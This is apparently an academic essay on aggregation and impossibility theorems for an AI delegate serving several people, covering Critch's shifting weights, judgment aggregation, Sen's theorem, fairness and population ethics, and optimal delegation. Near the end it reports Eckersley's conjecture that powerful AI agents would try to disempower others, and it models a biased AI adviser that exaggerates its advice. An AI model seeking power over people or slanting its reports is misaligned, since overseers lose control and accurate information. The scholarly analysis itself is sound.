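All these results require the group to prefer whatever its members unanimously prefer. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that this is a mistake when the members' reasons contradict each other. In their example, two gentlemen are due to fight a duel at dawn, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and not fighting at 0. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, he expects

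0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

so both want to fight. But one of them will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4. If they agreed that the first man had a chance p of winning, he would expect 6p − 5 and his opponent 1 − 6p. These add up to −4 whatever p is, so at least one of them would back out.

The two men agree about the duel only because they disagree both about who should win and about who will. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that whoever decides for these people needs a reason to build the bridge, and that their preferences provide one only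 through the reasons behind them, which here conflict.

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel. They don't claim that the duel shouldn't take place, so their argument is compatible with the view that adults are entitled to act on their own beliefs. This distinction matters for a delegate, which may have to arrange the duel or build the bridge rather than merely allow it.

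They propose a weaker condition that applies only to options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities (plus a constant).

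Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines how the group must handle disagreements. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Every member is indifferent between "the gym if it happens, the restaurant if not" and the reverse, so the group must be indifferent too. This means that the group also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities.

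The two sets of weights can differ, so a delegate could give a road engineer more influence over the estimated probability of ice without giving her more influence over where to go. In the duel example, equal weights give each man a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the duel's total expected utility is −4. The group therefore opposes the duel, although both men want it. The condition alone still allows negative weights or a group that follows one person, and ruling these out requires further conditions.

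Averaging has a weakness of its own, which Mongin illustrates with an urn. Suppose 5 of its 100 balls are white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, privately look at it and put it back. The delegate then asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 5 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both give this answer, their average is also 5 per cent. But the delegate can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. This problem is known as complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises it against the weaker condition too, since people may agree on a probability only because they have different private information.

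The problem in the urn example disappears if Ana and Ben hear each other's answers before giving their final ones. A delegate should therefore let people share what they know before it averages their beliefs. But people might not be honest, because exaggerating shifts an average of beliefs just as it shifts an average of preferred temperatures. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies this kind of misreporting.

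Mongin cautiously favours another approach, in which unanimity counts only for the value of outcomes and the decision-maker works out the probabilities separately. An AI that forecasts better than its principals could then apply its own probabilities to their utilities. But its principals would have to trust its forecasts, and they might all object to what it did. Values and facts are also hard to separate. For instance, people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they believe about its effects.

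### Critch's shifting weights

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) keeps the unanimity condition and gives up something else. He imagines two nations that could share a powerful AI or race to build one each. They are more likely to share if the AI's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy looks better to one nation without looking worse to the other. Each nation judges the policies by its own beliefs.

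Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

| Policy | What Alice expects | What Bob expects | Total they will actually get |
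|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. But a robot that sees the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's share of the weight is below one-third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. If it is above two-thirds, the robot gives Alice the whole cake, and if it is in between, the robot cuts the cake in half. The colour doesn't affect any of these choices. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but no way of choosing between them gives both people 27.

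Critch's theorem describes the policies that are Pareto optimal. At each step, the AI must choose the action that maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and o is everything the AI has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability the first principal assigned to those observations, given the AI's actions. E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility according to their own beliefs, and the second principal's terms are defined the same way. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the ratio of their weights becomes 90 to 10. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20.

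The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Because the AI can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] at the outset, for some weights w₁ and w₂. An AI would behave the same way if it thought there was a probability w₁ that Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility is the one that counts, and a probability w₂ that the same is true for Bob. It would update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, shifting weight towards whoever predicted the observation better. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

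This is consistent with Mongin's theorem because the AI no longer keeps its beliefs and utilities separate. Its goals depend on whose predictions come true. Critch acknowledges that many people consider mixing "is" and "ought" in this way an error.

Small differences in accuracy can have large effects. Suppose Ana thinks each morning has a 60 per cent chance of ice, Ben thinks 40 per cent, and neither ever revises their estimate. Each icy morning multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by 1.5, and each ice-free morning divides it by 1.5. If seven of the first ten mornings are icy, her relative weight rises by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If 60 of the first hundred are icy, it rises by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. From then on, the car will give very little weight to Ben's preferences, even on matters unrelated to the weather, such as dinner, because his estimate of the chance of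 ice was less accurate.

Ben might have accepted this arrangement at the start, but only because he expected to win, so the agreement is spurious, like the duellists'. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people widely accept trade based on different tastes because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that someone is mistaken. They would respect a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The bet on the cake fails this test, because Alice would accept it only if she thought the chance of red was above two-thirds, and Bob only if he thought it was below one-third.

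Critch lists other limitations:

- Pareto optimality is a weak standard. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can meet it.
- The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she may prefer to trade some of her weight for it.
- A principal may be better off without the shared AI, and the theorem doesn't take this into account.
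- Principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs and utilities.

Critch and Russell add that the principals must be willing to uphold the agreement after the AI has settled their bets. A nation that has lost nearly all its weight would have little reason to do so. The theorem therefore shows what principals would find attractive in advance, which may be neither fair nor stable. It also shows that a shared AI with fixed weights can look worse to all its principals than one that shifts weight between them according to their bets.

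### Yes-or-no judgements

Groups often have to answer questions that are logically connected. Suppose a car told a restaurant about a passenger's allergy, and Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide whether it broke a rule against sharing private information without permission. The car broke the rule if the information was private and it had no permission to share it.

| | Was it private? | Was there no permission? | Did the car break the rule? |
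|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the group votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from those results, it finds that the car broke the rule, but if it votes directly on the conclusion, it finds that the car did not. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

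Claims that majorities accept can even imply a conclusion that everyone rejects. In another of their examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Each claim therefore has majority support, and together the claims imply that the workers should give up the pay rise, but every worker is against it.

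List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies when at least two people judge two independent claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are rational in the sense of the last condition.
- It ignores who holds which judgement.
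- It treats all claims alike, and decides each one only from people's judgements on that claim.
- The group's judgements are rational: it accepts every claim or its negation but never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

The second and third conditions together mean that only the number of supporters matters. In the car example, let P be "it was private" and Q be "there was no permission". P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. It can't accept all three, because they contradict each other. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so it must accept "P and Q". That implies P, which the group has rejected. A similar argument works for any larger odd number of people. If the number is even, half may accept "P and Q" and the other half "not both P and Q", and the group must then accept both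 or neither.

Groups can escape the impossibility by giving up one of the conditions. If people can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents, majority voting among an odd number of people gives consistent results. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. A group could also give one person the authority to resolve contradictions. Or it could vote only on certain claims and deduce the rest, as a court does when it votes on the premises. This keeps the group consistent, but whoever chooses which claims to vote on can determine the verdict.

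Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theorem as the first of a long list. The same problem arises with numbers, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains. Suppose three people estimate the benefits of a new road:

| | Daily users | Minutes saved per user | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 |
| Ben | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
| Chloe | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
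| Median | 5,000 | 5 | 9,000 |

The median number of users times the median saving is 25,000 minutes, not 9,000. Averages don't match either, since the average total is about 14,300.

### Principles chosen by vote

These problems also affect attempts to govern an AI by written principles. In constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a language model compares possible answers using a list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public proposed and voted on the principles. The researchers kept the statements with support above a threshold, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. They acknowledge that each of these choices could make the constitution less faithful to what the public wanted.

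*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it voted against them. The theory of judgement aggregation implies that the principles may also lead to results that nobody wanted, because people vote on general statements and the model draws the conclusions, much as in the workers' example.

The statements that pass may also contradict each other. Suppose people vote on three:

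- The AI should always answer medical questions honestly.
- The AI should never upset anyone.
- Honest answers to medical questions sometimes upset people.

Ana rejects the second statement and Ben rejects the first. Chloe rejects the third because she thinks gentle wording always prevents distress. Each person is consistent, but all three statements pass by two votes to one.

A higher threshold can prevent this. Anyone whose views are consistent rejects at least one of the three statements, so the statements can't all have more than two-thirds support. But ruling out a contradiction that takes ten statements to produce can require a threshold of 90 per cent. Few principles might then pass, leaving the AI to decide more cases without guidance from the vote.

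Even a consistent list of principles doesn't settle what to do when two of them favour different answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) observes that developers often leave this to the language model that applies the list, which then sets the priorities implicitly. It proposes keeping the principles fixed and comparing several ways of combining them, such as taking a majority vote or following whichever applicable principle has been most accurate. If these methods often give different answers, the written principles leave much of the decision to whoever picks the method.

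## Conflicts between moral requirements: rights, fairness and future people

Even if a delegate knows what everyone wants, gets honest answers and forecasts perfectly, its principals may give it requirements that it cannot all meet. They may want it to leave private choices to each person and also to do whatever everybody prefers. They may expect it to treat two groups fairly under two definitions of fairness at once, or to follow several principles about future people that each sound obvious. Each of these combinations can be inconsistent, and learning more about people's preferences would not remove the inconsistency.

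### Sen's theorem

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule can always avoid cycles while meeting Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain and unanimity as well as a condition Sen called minimal liberalism. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have a pair of options that they alone decide between.

The options in such a pair are supposed to differ only in something private, such as whether a person sleeps on their back or their side.

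Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene, and two people called the Prude and the Lewd. The Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the Lewd read it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would rather the Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
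| Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his business, so "nobody" ranks above "the Prude". The Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and that choice is his business, so "the Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men would rather the Prude read it than the Lewd, so "the Prude" ranks above "the Lewd". These rankings form a cycle, so whatever a delegate does with the book, it must override one man's private choice or a preference both men share.

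The same thing can happen when the private matters are unrelated. Suppose Ana has the right to decide between w and x, and Ben between y and z. From best to worst, Ana ranks the options z, w, x, y and Ben ranks them x, y, z, w. Everyone else also prefers x to y and z to w. Ana's right then puts w above x, unanimity puts x above y, Ben's right puts y above z, and unanimity puts z above w.

Sen's theorem is harder to escape than Arrow's because it doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives or a fully transitive ranking. Comparing utilities between people doesn't remove the conflict by itself. A delegate that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights, always respects unanimity, so for some sets of preferences it must override private choices. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, found that such comparisons can restore consistency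 if rights are also restricted, so that people may exercise them only where this fits John Rawls's priority for the worst off.

How troubling the theorem is depends on how plausible the rights are. Mishra applies it to people who rate a chatbot's answers about a political party. The rights have little appeal there, because what a chatbot tells everyone is not any one rater's private matter.

### Rights as moves in a game

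Suppose each man has his own copy of the book. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, credit the economist Ben Fine with noticing in 1975 that the example is then a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that both dislike. The table uses their payoffs for that game, with the Prude's first:

| | The Lewd doesn't read | The Lewd reads |
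|---|---|---|
| The Prude reads | 5, 5 | −1, 6 |
| The Prude doesn't read | 6, −1 | 0, 0 |

The Prude gains a point by not reading and the Lewd gains a point by reading, whatever the other does. They each end up with 0 points, although both could have had 5.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights do not belong in a collective ranking. In his account, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. In this example, the Prude leaves his book shut and the Lewd opens his, which leaves society nothing to decide. Several economists developed this idea by treating a right as a set of permitted moves in a game.

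This captures some freedoms better than Sen's definition does. In an example from Allan Gibbard, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. Suppose Ana wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to differ from her. If each of them decides between any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, their rights form a cycle even without the unanimity condition. Ben would change out of a match, Ana would change to restore it, and so on. If the right is to put on whichever shirt one likes, there is no contradiction, because both can exercise it even though one of them will be disappointed with the outcome.

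The payoffs above show that the conflict with unanimity remains. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) points out that the economists who proposed the game version did not claim that it removed the conflict, and that later work proved several forms of Sen's theorem for the game version. Nozick's approach settles the conflict in favour of rights.

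It also leaves open which moves to permit. If a smoker and a non-smoker share a room, a right to smoke and a right to clean air both look reasonable, but the rules of the game can include only one. Michael Farrell, another critic of Sen, held that a purely private matter isn't a social choice, but conceded that where to draw the line is a major political issue. The designers of a delegate would have to draw that line before the delegate could respect it.

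### Giving up a right, or a preference

Under Gibbard's own solution, from 1974, a person waives a right if insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to something they like no better than what they were trying to avoid. There is only one copy of the book, so if the Prude insists on not reading it, the Lewd will read it, which the Prude likes even less. The Prude therefore waives his right and reads the book, which both men prefer to the Lewd reading it.

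This works well if the two men actually make a bargain. They would still need a way to enforce it, because once the Lewd has promised to leave the book alone, the Prude would rather not read it either. Checking that the Prude has read it would intrude on the privacy that the right was meant to protect. And the Prude hasn't agreed to anything if a delegate merely calculates from his preferences that he ought to waive his right, and hands him the book.

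Sen would rather weaken unanimity. A person may have a preference about someone else's private life and still not want it to count. In Suzumura's reconstruction, a liberal wants a preference of theirs to count only if it is compatible with everyone's rights. If the Prude is a liberal, his wish to read the book himself rather than leave it to the Lewd no longer counts, and the Lewd reads it. One liberal is enough to remove the conflict in any group, provided that the rights don't contradict each other. Suzumura adds that a well-informed umpire could work out for a liberal which preferences to withdraw. A delegate might make a good umpire, but it can't decide on people's behalf that they are liberals.

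Saari and Petron would limit the rights instead. They propose that a right should lapse when its use overrides another person's strong preference, meaning that the other person ranks a third option between the two at stake. Each man's choice does this in Sen's example. They state that no cycle can then occur, which is true for two people but not for three. In the earlier passenger example, Ana ranks the options gym, restaurant, home; Ben ranks them restaurant, home, gym; and Chloe ranks them home, gym, restaurant. If Ana decides between the gym and home, Ben between the restaurant and the gym, and Chloe between home and the restaurant, then the gym ranks above home, home above the restaurant, and the restaurant above the gym. No right lapses, because these choices override only preferences between options that are next to each other in a person's ranking.

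Such a limit also gives the most power to those who object most to how others live. Replying to two early critics, Sen (1971) rejected a similar view, that freedom of choice has no special claim whenever a choice affects other people's welfare. He wrote that a principle is an "empty box" if it protects an action only while nobody objects to it.

### Does the theorem matter?

Some philosophers doubt that the theorem tells us much about liberalism. Few liberals think that society must carry out every unanimous preference, least of all when it rests on a wish to control what someone else reads. Sen himself concluded that it is unsound to apply unanimity without asking about people's motives. However, List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds a version of the same problem for republican freedom, on which people are free if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with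 them.

The doubts are less reassuring when decisions are delegated to a machine. A liberal can decline to act on a meddlesome preference, but a machine that maximises preference satisfaction has no reason to do so. With the payoffs in the table, it would make the Prude read and stop the Lewd from reading, because that yields a total of 10 and no other result yields more than 5. The machine would overrule each man about his own reading. To prevent this, designers have to exclude some preferences or bar the machine from making some decisions.

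Giving each user a personalized AI would partly do the second of these. If the Prude's assistant controls only the Prude's reading and the Lewd's assistant only the Lewd's, both men's rights are protected, but the outcome is neither man's first choice. Their assistants could then negotiate a bargain, which would be better than Gibbard's imagined waivers because the users could refuse it. But separation doesn't satisfy preferences about other people. Even if the two men lived in separate simulated worlds, the Prude would still mind what the Lewd was reading in the other one.

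Personalization also protects users only from each other. Under delegated control, the Prude's own assistant might decide that the novel would do him good.

### Two kinds of fairness

Some American courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend and 10 per cent of people with a low score do. The score is then equally calibrated, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. Suppose also that the groups have different base rates, with half of group 1 reoffending and a fifth of group 2.

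| Per 100 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 48 | 12 |
| High score, don't reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Low score, reoffend | 2 | 8 |
| Low score, don't reoffend | 18 | 72 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 32/50 = 64% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 2/50 = 4% | 8/20 = 40% |

Among people who don't reoffend, those in group 1 are more than six times as likely to get a high score. In 2017, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published proofs that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Chouldechova's follows from an identity. If p is the base rate, v the share of people with high scores who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders with low scores, then the share of non-reoffenders with high scores is

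p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the results can match only if both results are zero, which requires v = 1. A low score can then mean the same thing in both groups only if m is also zero, in which case the score predicts perfectly.

More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict, so better data help more here than with Sen's theorem. But a delegate that has to ration bail, loans or medical tests will never predict perfectly. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica criticised a widely used score called COMPAS for its unequal error rates, and the company that developed it answered that the score was equally calibrated. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the theorem doesn't determine which kind of fairness should take priority.

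### Adding people

A delegate that acts for the long run also affects how many people will live and how well. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that our judgements about this quickly lead to trouble. Suppose there are 100 people who each have a welfare of 10, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. Adding another 100 people with a welfare of 4 does not seem to make things worse, since the newcomers are glad to be alive and the others lose nothing. Now suppose that all 200 had a welfare of 8. This seems better, because the total rises from 1,400 to 1,600 and everyone has an equal share.

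So 200 people at 8 appear to be better than 100 people at 10. Repeating the two steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, but which is supposedly better than the original. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The puzzle that leads to it is called the mere addition paradox.

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned such puzzles into theorems. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes one with four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

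- Quality: there is some population with equal and very high welfare that is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take a well-off group, a low level of welfare, and any level in between. If enough people at the low level join the group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the level in between.
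- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, each with equal welfare, the one with higher welfare is better.

The proof needs four populations. The numbers here are for illustration, with a welfare of 3 or less counting as barely worth living:

| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, and 999 million more at 1 |
| C | 1 billion people at 2 |
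| D | 1 billion people at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that B is at least as good as A. Inequality aversion implies that C is at least as good as B, and if 999 million extra people are not enough for this, we can add more. Egalitarian dominance implies that D is better than C. D is therefore better than A, but the quality condition implies that A is at least as good as D.

Another theorem by Arrhenius, published in 2000, shows that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Yampolskiy draws on these six in *On Controllability of AI*. Maximising total welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion. Maximising average welfare leads to what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that adding tortured people can be better than adding happy ones. For example, if a million people have a welfare of 100, adding a million more at 50 lowers the average to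 75, while adding a thousand at −100 lowers it only to 99.8. Combining the two aims does not solve the problem because, as Eckersley notes, weights that seem sensible for today's population could leave the average with almost no influence in a much larger one.

The obvious way out is to give up the quality condition and accept the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers said in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. Their statement makes this way out more respectable, but they didn't claim that the conclusion is true, let alone that anyone should build a machine to act on it.

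### Objectives that leave some questions open

Eckersley, a computer scientist, argues that it would be irresponsible to build any one of the unwelcome conclusions into a system that makes high-stakes decisions, such as a medical or military system or a more general AI. A tool that allocates doctors' time, for example, trades some people's length of life against other people's quality of life or fertility.

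Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem. If the result is a reward function, it still ranks every outcome, so it must violate one of the conditions. People who compare the populations in the table two at a time could also endorse every step of the cycle. And everyone who gives feedback is alive now, which may bias the objective against future people.

Eckersley therefore proposes that such systems should have incomplete or uncertain objectives. One version is a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than, worse than or equal to another, or the comparison can be undecided. He proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must then be undecided. If only the comparison between A and D were undecided, the other three would still imply that D is better than A, which would settle it. He suggests that this requirement may be met by John Broome's theory,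 in which there is a vague range of welfare where adding a person makes the world neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

In the other version, the system gives a probability that one outcome is better than another, such as 70 per cent. Eckersley shows that with a cycle of k steps, at least one condition must have a chance of 1/k or more of being wrong. Every complete ranking breaks the cycle somewhere, so the chances of a break at each step add up to at least 1. For the four populations, the minimum is 25 per cent. Egalitarian dominance seems almost beyond doubt, and if we give it no chance of being wrong, at least one of the other three conditions must have a chance of a third or more.

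Eckersley suggests that a delegate could take the action most likely to be best if its lead over the next is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose the delegate considers four rankings equally likely, each of which breaks the cycle at a different step. Each population then comes top in one ranking and has a 25 per cent chance of being best, so the delegate asks for supervision. If it compared the populations two at a time instead, it would find B better than A, C better than B, D better than C and A better than D, each with 75 per cent confidence. These judgements form a cycle, like the majorities in the car.

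Eckersley acknowledges that the main difficulty, especially with a partial order, is deciding what to do when the objective does not determine a choice. The delegate could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the undecided options as equal, or do more research. None of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a decision, since patients go untreated if a hospital's software takes no action.

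The gaps may also be very large. Most big policies affect who will be born, so any of them might involve an undecided comparison. Broome noticed that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy lowers the welfare of everyone alive from 100 to 90 and adds people within the vague range. Adding those people seems neutral, so the harm to everyone else ought to make the policy bad, but the theory can leave the comparison undecided. A delegate that treated either choice as permissible in such cases could harm many people without ever doing anything its objective ranked as worse.

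Over a series of choices, a delegate might switch from plan A to plan B, which it can't compare with A, and then to plan C, which it can't compare with B but which is plainly worse than A. It could avoid this by remembering the plans it has given up and refusing any plan worse than one of them.

Eckersley offers another reason to accept the gaps. He conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, who might get in the way. He also conjectures that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of aims. He doesn't prove either claim, and an uncertain agent could also want power to keep its options open until it settles on its objectives.

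The safest of his rules is to ask for supervision, which suspends delegated control on exactly the questions where the conditions conflict. The supervisors can't rank the same four populations in a way that satisfies all four conditions either. But they can argue about which condition to give up, and reverse their decision later if its effects can still be undone.

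## How much discretion to give a delegate

A delegate that acts alone on some questions and asks for supervision on others has limited discretion. In the standard economic model of this, the delegate knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different, and the principal can't pay it to act as the principal wants. The principal can ask for advice, or hand over the decision entirely or within limits, but loses something in every case.

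### Advice, discretion and limits

Suppose an AI knows how long Ana should exercise today, and Ana doesn't. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 hour. If she exercises for a hours, her loss is (a − θ)², so being twice as far off is four times as bad. The AI's own loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. Let b be 0.1, so the AI always wants her to exercise six minutes more than the right amount.

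If Ana decides without knowing θ, her best choice is half an hour. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could ask the AI for advice. If she followed it exactly, the AI would add six minutes to the right amount. If she subtracted six minutes to correct for this, the AI would add twelve. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, in equilibrium, such an adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true value.

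The lengths of the intervals follow from the AI's incentives. Ana responds to each report by choosing the middle of the interval. When θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between their midpoints, so its ideal, θ + b, must be halfway between them. If the intervals have lengths L₁ and L₂, the midpoints are L₁/2 below the boundary and L₂/2 above it, which gives

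b = (L₂ − L₁)/4, and therefore L₂ = L₁ + 4b.

Each interval is 0.4 longer than the one before. Two intervals fit into the hour, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7, but three would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 hours. The AI can therefore tell Ana only whether the right amount is above or below 18 minutes. She does 39 minutes if it is above and 9 if it is below. An interval of length L adds L³/12 to her expected loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031. She could do worse, because if she ignores what the AI tells her, it has no reason to tell her anything useful.

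With full discretion, the AI always chooses θ + 0.1, and Ana's loss is 0.1² = 0.010. This is a third of the loss with advice, although the AI is just as biased. When it chooses 36 minutes, Ana can infer that 30 would be better, but she has committed not to change the choice. If the AI expected her to break that commitment, it would exaggerate, and she would again get only vague advice.

Ana can do slightly better by setting limits. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, describe the general problem, in which a principal who can't make payments offers a set of permitted decisions. The economist Bengt Holmström had already solved Ana's case. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, restate his result, which is that she should allow everything up to a cap. If the cap is c, the AI reaches it whenever θ is at least c − 0.1. Ana's best single choice for all those values is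 their average, so

c = ((c − 0.1) + 1)/2, which gives c = 0.9, or 54 minutes.

The AI still adds six minutes whenever θ is below 0.8, which contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to her loss. When θ is above 0.8, she always does 54 minutes, which contributes the integral of (0.9 − θ)² from 0.8 to 1, or about 0.0007. Her total loss is about 0.0087.

No arrangement brings the loss to zero. That would require Ana to do exactly θ hours for every θ, but the AI could then get the extra six minutes by acting as if θ were 0.1 higher. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work proving that, under conditions that hold here, a simple interval of permitted decisions is optimal even among schemes that use chance. The smallest possible loss for any bias b up to one half is therefore b² − 4b³/3, which is positive unless b is zero.

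| Bias | Most informative advice | Full discretion | Discretion with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved that a principal should hand over a decision rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Ana should stop delegating when the bias reaches about 0.29. The AI's advice is already worthless at 0.25, because a second interval no longer fits. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

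### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision. If a principal knows little about a delegate's proposal and the delegate's interests are close enough to her own, she does best to approve it, because anything she picked herself might be worse. The delegate then has real authority, even though the principal has formal authority and could reject the proposal.

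In their model, both sides must work to find out which projects are good. The principal succeeds with probability E and the delegate with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the delegate's favourite is worth αB, where α measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she expects

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if she has formal authority
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the delegate has it.

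If she gives up formal authority, she loses control, but the delegate works harder because she can no longer overrule what it finds. Suppose that E is one half and B is 1. The delegate gets 1 from its own favourite project and 0.2 from hers, and its chance of finding a project, e, equals what it gains by finding one. If she keeps formal authority, finding a project helps the delegate only when she hasn't found one, so e is 0.5. If she gives it up, the delegate gets 1 by finding a project and expects only 0.1 otherwise, so e rises to 0.9. Handing over authority raises her payoff from 0.725 to 0.86 when α is 0.9, but lowers it from 0.625 to 0.5 when α is 0.5.

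Ball and Gao study another way to motivate a delegate that has to work for its information. If Ana's AI didn't check her sleep and health data, it would choose 36 minutes, which is the average plus its bias. Forbidding choices close to 36 minutes makes ignorance worse for the AI. Ball and Gao prove that if the bias is small enough, the best set of permitted decisions has both a gap like this and a cap. They also find that, for some levels of effort needed to gather information, a principal is better off with a slightly biased delegate than with an unbiased one.

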